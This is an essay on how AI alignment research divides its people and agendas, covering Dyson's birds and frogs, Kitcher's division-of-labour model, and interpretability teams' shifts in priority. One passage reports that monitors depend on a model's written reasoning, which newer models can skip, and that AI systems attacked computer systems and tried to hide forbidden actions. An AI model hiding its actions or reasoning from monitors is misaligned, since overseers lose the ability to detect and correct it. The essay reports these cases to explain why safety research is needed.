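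This is close to what Turner asked for, since people have better reason to extend a result to later systems if they know which mechanism produced it and can check that those systems still have the mechanism. The framework alone can't show that future developers will train their systems similarly.

### The part temperament might play

Even so, temperament may influence which evidence people find convincing. McGrath wondered whether he favoured experiments because he lacked imagination, or as "a crutch for a lack of theoretical brilliance", and whether a preference for theory met an equally deep need in other people. Such an influence is plausible where the evidence is thin. Ruthenis and Turner, for example, knew the same facts about language models and humans but found different comparisons natural.

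But temperament cannot fully explain the disputes, because people change their minds. Cammarata worked on the research that helped make superposition a standard idea, and he now argues against it. McGrath could name the circumstances in which he would want more theory. Nobody in these exchanges measured temperament, so its influence is a guess. If it does have an influence, that would not show which side is right, but it might help explain why the argument has lasted so long, and it would give each side a reason to be suspicious of the evidence it favours.

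### Who sets the problems

Dyson's distinction fits arguments about research agendas better, because his essay is partly about them. Hilbert posed problems for others to solve, while Manin preferred programmes that grow from a unifying idea. Anthropic's interpretability team long had a programme like Manin's, which aimed to break a neural network into understandable components and explain how they together produce everything the model does. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compared the goal to an MRI scan that would fully reveal a model's inner workings.

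In December 2026 the team announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) that it had changed course and now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within six to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proved difficult, while tools that translate internal activity into ordinary text were making progress. The need for such work had also become more urgent. Monitors often rely on the reasoning that a model writes out, but Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing any. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators wanted to know what the models had been "thinking" at the time.

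In Dyson's terms, this looks like a move from a bird's programme towards a list of problems for frogs, though the team doesn't use those words. The fit is imperfect. The old programme also needed much close work on single components, and a study as narrow as the one on harmful multiple-choice questions could serve either agenda. The team also continues to do basic science, including work on how models generalise from their training. The biggest change was in how soon the team expected results to be useful, and Dyson writes little about deadlines in his essay.

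Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier, and its reasons show who is well placed to revise an agenda. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a combination of a few features that people may be able to interpret. It judged progress by how accurately a small number of features could reproduce the original activity. Nanda and colleagues came to think that they could learn little from improvements on this measure, because nobody knew how much accuracy was enough. They learned more from trying to use the autoencoders. For example, they had predicted that classifiers built on these features would perform better on unfamiliar data, but that prediction mostly proved false.

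So the people who did the detailed work discovered that the agenda was going wrong, and they had the authority to change it. An employee may not be free to ignore an agenda in the way Hilbert's frogs could ignore his list. Dan Hendrycks, a long-standing critic of this kind of interpretability research, complained in reply to the DeepMind team that the approach had dominated for years partly because the community deferred too much to Chris Olah, the approach's best-known advocate.

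Richard Ngo, who has worked at both DeepMind and OpenAI, objected to how such teams now choose problems. He argued that asking in advance what a project will achieve steers people away from important science, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the effects of their theories before inventing them. He also thought that much of a generation of safety researchers had settled for small reductions in risk and no longer aimed to understand intelligence, though he later clarified that Nanda's team was not his main target.

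Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind replied that some people simply believe small steps can reduce the risk substantially, and that most progress happens that way. Wei Dai, another participant, pointed out that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the progress that made AI dangerous. Although Ngo's examples are famous successes and don't show how many equally curious people found nothing, they do show that a rule requiring a forecast of the benefits would have excluded some of the most valuable work in history.

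Ngo returned to agendas in 2026, after an alignment organisation called Resolution offered him a research post and then withdrew it. By his account, its leaders feared that his public political statements would put off other recruits. Most of his complaint is about freedom of inquiry, but he also considered whether Resolution mainly wanted people to work on directions it had already scoped out. He thought this could be reasonable, and that ARC seemed to do it. He worried that Resolution had enough money, and planned to hire broadly enough, to become the main place where people gather to do principled work on alignment while remaining a restrictive place to think. This is one side's account, and it doesn't establish that Resolution limits which research questions its staff may ask.

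The concern also applies to the Singularity Institute, which planned its team in 2012 by starting from a problem it had already chosen and looking for people able to solve it. An organisation that hires this way can make fast progress if the problem is well chosen. But because it has selected people for their willingness to work on that problem, it may have few people who would notice if the choice was a mistake.

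### When a field has no agreed problems

Reinforcement learning is a cautionary example of a field with plenty of problems but no agreement on what solving them would prove. In *RL is bottlenecked by evaluation, not algorithms*, Vinitsky (2026) asks why researchers still rely on variants of PPO, an algorithm from around 2016, after a decade of work on alternatives, and answers that the field cannot rank them. Researchers test algorithms on Atari games or school mathematics only to learn whether an improvement will carry over to some other problem, which they seldom specify. He argues that knowledge does not accumulate without an agreed way to infer such transfer from a benchmark score.

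Some parts of alignment research have less evidence to guide them than that. CaML asked forum users whether work on s-risks, the risk that AI causes suffering on an enormous scale, was on track, and only three of 73 respondents agreed that it was. Some of the others explained that the area lacks clear feedback and that it is hard to say what progress would look like.

The DeepMind team's remedy is the proxy task, a measurable problem that stands in for the real goal. The team considers a proxy task good if success on it would make researchers believe they had come closer to that goal. One commenter welcomed this as a sign of a maturing field, quoting Thomas Kuhn's view that a scientific paradigm wins support by solving a few problems its practitioners regard as acute. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a LessWrong review that broadly supports the change, warns that the harder people work to do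 well on a proxy, the more likely it is to diverge from the real goal.

Hilbert's list largely avoided this difficulty. Mathematicians agree on what a proof is, so they could tell whether someone had solved one of his well-defined problems. An alignment researcher who succeeds at a proxy task still has to persuade colleagues that the success will carry over to systems nobody has built yet.

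## Does "we need both" tell a field how to divide its researchers?

Dyson says that mathematics needs both birds and frogs, but he gives no ratio. A field could need both kinds of researcher and still do best with ninety-nine of one for every one of the other, so his claim is not enough to decide how a field should divide its people and money among approaches.

"We need both" supports deliberately dividing researchers between approaches only if further premises hold. Each approach must have some chance of success. Each researcher who joins an approach must add less than the one before, because otherwise it may be best to put everyone on the most promising approach. And researchers must be unlikely to spread out well on their own, because otherwise nobody would need to intervene.

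Dyson's one argument about numbers concerns string theory. He thought it glorious to be among the first thousand string theorists and much less so to be among the tenth thousand. By his count there were about ten thousand, and if the fashion changed, nine thousand of them might lose their jobs and be too specialised to find others. He blamed part of the crowding on cost, because the head of a poor physics department can't afford a modern laboratory but can afford a couple of string theorists. Dyson wanted to offer alternatives to young people who found the subject exciting, so that economic necessity didn't push them into it, but he didn't want to discourage them.

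This worry is about too many people working in one subject, and it has little to do with birds and frogs, since string theory had both. But it supports the third premise, because it describes a way that hiring can crowd a field without anyone deciding that the field deserves so many people.

### A model of the best split

The philosopher Philip Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, supplied the missing premises in a mathematical model. In his example, chemists want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study X-ray photographs of it or guess and build models. They all agree that X-rays give a chemist a better chance, so they all use X-rays. "They are still working on the problem," Kitcher writes, because only guesswork would have succeeded. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few had chosen the less promising method.

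To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose a field has 100 researchers and two approaches, A and B, at most one of which can succeed. If n people work on A, its chance of success is 0.6(1 − e^(−n/20)). This chance never exceeds 0.6, and each additional person adds about 5% less to it than the previous one. If m people work on B, its chance of success is 0.3(1 − e^(−m/20)). Because the approaches can't both succeed, the field's overall chance is the sum of the two.

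If all 100 people work on A, the chance of success is 0.60. Kitcher's formula gives the best number for A as 50 + 10 ln(0.6/0.3), or about 57. With the other 43 on B, the chance rises to 0.83. An even split lowers that by less than half a percentage point, so the field gains a lot by dividing its people even if it doesn't find the exact best split.

Suppose the work goes more slowly, so that 100 replaces 20 in both formulas. The best number for A becomes 50 + 50 ln(0.6/0.3), or about 85, which leaves 15 for B. A is now so far from saturated that almost everyone is more useful there. The best split gives a 0.385 chance of success, only slightly better than the 0.379 from putting everyone on A. An even split gives 0.354, which is worse than either.

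In the model, B should also get nobody if its ceiling, its chance of success with unlimited people, is too low. The cutoff is about 0.004 in the first case and about 0.22 in the second, so in the second case someone who gives B at most a one-in-five chance should put no one on it. Whether a field needs both approaches therefore depends on how quickly extra people raise each one's chance of success, as well as on how promising each one is. Someone who thinks an approach is hopeless can accept all of Kitcher's reasoning and still consistently reject that approach. People who disagree about whether theory or experiment can work on alignment disagree about the ceilings, which are inputs to the model.

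### When a few people are not enough

Kitcher also considered returns that stay low until an approach has a critical mass of people, then rise quickly, then level off. Suppose that A and B keep their ceilings of 0.6 and 0.3 but each needs 40 people to reach it. Any split that gives both at least 40 achieves the full 0.9, but a lone researcher on B has a chance of only about 1 in 1,800. With returns like these, a field gains almost nothing by keeping one or two people on an approach for the sake of balance.

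He also asked whether researchers could reach a good split without a central planner. If they care only about a prize, and everyone on the successful approach is equally likely to win it, a crowded approach becomes unattractive because its chance of success is divided among many people. In the first version of the example, researchers would stop switching with 72 on A and 28 on B, where the chance of success is 0.81, very near the best a planner could achieve.

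It would fail where B needs a critical mass. Someone working on A with 99 others has a 0.006 chance of the prize, and moving to B alone would cut that chance by about nine-tenths. If twenty people moved together, each would have a 0.0075 chance, and others would then want to join them. Kitcher concluded that a laboratory head who can take a whole group to a new method may make a community more flexible. Prize-seeking also poorly describes researchers who most want to prevent a disaster, since they would gain from someone else's success too. They might choose the less promising approach for the common good, but they would need to know how many others were already working on it.

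Kitcher's model covers only one meaning of "we need both". His chemists need just one method to succeed, so the second is a hedge. Dyson often has another meaning in mind, as when frogs work out the details of structures that birds first saw, and the field may then need both contributions. If A and B must both succeed, and their chances are independent, the field should multiply the two chances instead of adding them. The best split is then 50–50 in both versions of the example, whatever the ceilings are. This is a much stronger case for balance, but it holds only if neither kind of work can succeed without the other, which an experimenter who thinks theory adds nothing will deny.

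### Mavericks and followers

So far the researchers differ only in what they work on, but Dyson's birds and frogs also differ in how they work, and a field might benefit from that variety too. In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (2009), Weisberg and Muldoon looked for such a benefit in a computer simulation. They represented a research topic as a grid of about ten thousand squares. Each square was a possible approach, and its height was the importance of what the approach would reveal. The grid was flat except for two hills. The simulated scientists started on the flat part and could see only the squares next to them. "Followers" preferred squares that others had already visited, and "mavericks" preferred unvisited ones.

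Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, whereas ten followers never did. A group of 400 followers explored only 17% of the important squares, but adding ten mavericks raised the figure to 28%. Weisberg and Muldoon thought the mavericks had helped the followers get unstuck. Since being a maverick probably takes more resources, they concluded that the best community would have many followers and a few mavericks, though they said the exact balance was hard to state.

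Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that the followers were stuck because of a coding error in the program. The rule should have sent a follower to a visited square only if that square was higher than its own. The program also accepted squares of equal height, so a follower alone on flat ground moved back and forth endlessly between the same two squares. With the error fixed, 100 followers explored 23% of the important squares by themselves and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them. The mixed group still made more progress overall, but only because of the mavericks' own exploring.

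Alexander and colleagues then built a group whose members all followed the same rule. Each member swerved away from anyone who came close and, once on a hill, had a small chance at each step of guessing the way to the top. With 100 members, this group typically found both peaks in 37 steps, compared with 54 for the mavericks. So a uniform group can search well if its members avoid one another.

Kitcher's model supports having people in a field work on different projects. It doesn't address whether they should choose their projects in different ways, since all his scientists reason alike. Applied to Dyson's slogan, the model gives a funder a reason to support two approaches but not to recruit people of two temperaments.

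Variety of style may still help. In *The Epistemic Division of Labor Revisited*, Thoma (2014) built a different simulation, in which a mixture of explorers and people who extend existing work did better. The benefit appeared only if the scientists were flexible enough in choosing new topics and knew enough about work unlike their own, and it grew as they became more flexible and better informed. If that is right, a field gains little from having both types of researcher when they don't read each other's work. Alexander and colleagues doubted that such models could settle the question, because the results depend on the shape of the landscape, which nobody knows for a real subject.

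Mavericks and followers don't correspond to birds and frogs either. Abram Besicovitch, Dyson's model frog, solved the Kakeya problem in 1920 without knowing that Kakeya had posed it, and published the answer in a journal that people outside Russia couldn't get. He worked like a frog, studying one thing in detail, but he was also a maverick because nobody else was studying it.

### How alignment researchers divide now

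Counts of how many people work on each kind of alignment research are rough and depend heavily on what the counter includes. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts more than 500 people "in some sense" on what it calls iterative alignment, which means adjusting a model by training it on judgements of its output. Most of them are on the teams at AI companies that prepare models for release. The review gives 10 to 50 people for unlearning, the attempt to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model. It is based on public information and about two hours of work per entry. It also estimates that safety teams make up less than 5% of the staff at each of five large AI companies.

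A separate count in 2025, based on the websites of nearly 70 organisations and research groups, found about 620 full-time researchers in technical AI safety. That total is hard to reconcile with the figure of 500 for iterative alignment alone, unless the count left out most of the people who train models for release. About 120 of the 620 worked at places listed under interpretability, and only about a dozen at places listed under agent foundations or theory. The method was crude because each organisation had a single label, which put all 40 people counted at Anthropic under interpretability. A member of one research centre also said that its entry of 10 people should have been about 18.

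Published papers show a similar pattern. The three main machine-learning conferences accepted 2,328 papers on AI safety between 2019 and mid-2026, according to a count in which a language model classified every accepted paper by its title and abstract. Of these, 28% were on interpretability, 20% on alignment training, and about 1% (27 papers) on agent foundations. The count understates theoretical work, much of which appears on forums or as preprints. The count of organisations doesn't have that bias, and theory's share is very small there too.

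Dyson thought string theory was crowded because it was cheap. Alignment theory needs no large computers, so if low cost drove hiring, the field ought to have plenty of theorists. It is likelier that theorists are scarce because AI companies employ many of the researchers and want work that improves the models they sell.

These shares don't show what the field believes about theory, or that it has too few theorists, because the same division could come from people who think an approach is nearly worthless or from people who think it is fairly promising but slow. In the worked example, putting two people in a hundred on B is right if B's ceiling is about 0.005 in the first version, or about 0.23 in the slower version.

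Breakdowns of money by approach are harder to find. Of the conference papers, 120 acknowledged funding from Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), compared with 10 for the next philanthropic funder. Acknowledgements don't show grant sizes or what companies spend on their own staff. But if one foundation supports so much of the independent work, its mistakes about which approaches are promising could affect many groups at once. *A Genealogy of AI Safety*, a 2026 dataset of 323 events in 18 research directions, found that money and research attention rarely rose or fell at the same time, and that one tended to follow the other by years. The field could therefore fund an approach generously after its best opportunities had passed.

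Some people in the field have defended dividing effort among approaches for reasons close to Kitcher's. Anthropic said in 2023 that it was taking a portfolio approach because nobody knew how hard alignment would be, and it wanted research that would be useful whether the problem proved easy or hard. A researcher who surveyed the field's approaches in 2021 favoured interpretability but still wanted resources spread more evenly, partly because work on a neglected approach shows whether it deserves more resources. The worked example leaves out this benefit because it assumes that everyone already knows the ceilings.

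Even a laboratory that wants a particular mixture of researchers may be unable to impose it. Kitcher imagined a "philosopher-monarch" with complete control of the scientific workforce, but Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said, "I very rarely get to have anybody work on anything." Researchers who choose for themselves may still crowd into the same approaches. In *Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of 17 interviews from 2023 and early 2024, the more common criticisms of the field included a lack of independent thought and too much reliance on theoretical argument, though nobody from the theory-minded Machine Intelligence Research Institute took part.

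### If AI makes detailed work cheap

All these divisions assume that people do the work, but AI now does a growing share of it. In the slower version of the example, the best split is 85 people on A and 15 on B. If AI lets every researcher do the work of five, the effect is the same as changing 100 back to 20, and the best split returns to 57 and 43. If AI speeds up only A, the best split is about 55 and 45. Some people should then move from A to B, because 55 researchers with AI can achieve about 94% of A's possible value.

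If AI makes detailed work easy, this reasoning suggests that more researchers should look for unifying ideas and choose problems. Similarly, some AI safety organisations told MATS in late 2025 that they expected conceptual thinkers to become more valuable. But it is not obvious that AI is best at detailed work.

A test on everyday research tasks gives some evidence that it is. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Epoch AI, November 2026) gave six recent models tasks drawn from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. A field that let such systems choose its problems would probably get more of the kind of work it already had.

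Evidence from mathematics points the other way. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, December 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in six months, during a wave of AI results, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade. AI has also helped to connect distant subjects. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude uses automorphic forms to settle a question about primes, which in Dyson's terms looks at least partly like the work of a bird.

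The two findings are compatible because they concern different tasks. The mathematical problems were already much discussed, and a proof is either correct or not. Epoch AI's tasks came from its own research, and it had to judge the results by hand. This suggests that AI saves the most effort where someone has stated a problem precisely and can recognise a solution, whether the solution requires detailed work or a link between distant fields. In alignment research, that would favour moving people towards deciding which problems to set and whether success on them would carry over to future systems. But Epoch AI's results cover six models on one organisation's tasks, and a division of labour based on them could be out of date within a year.
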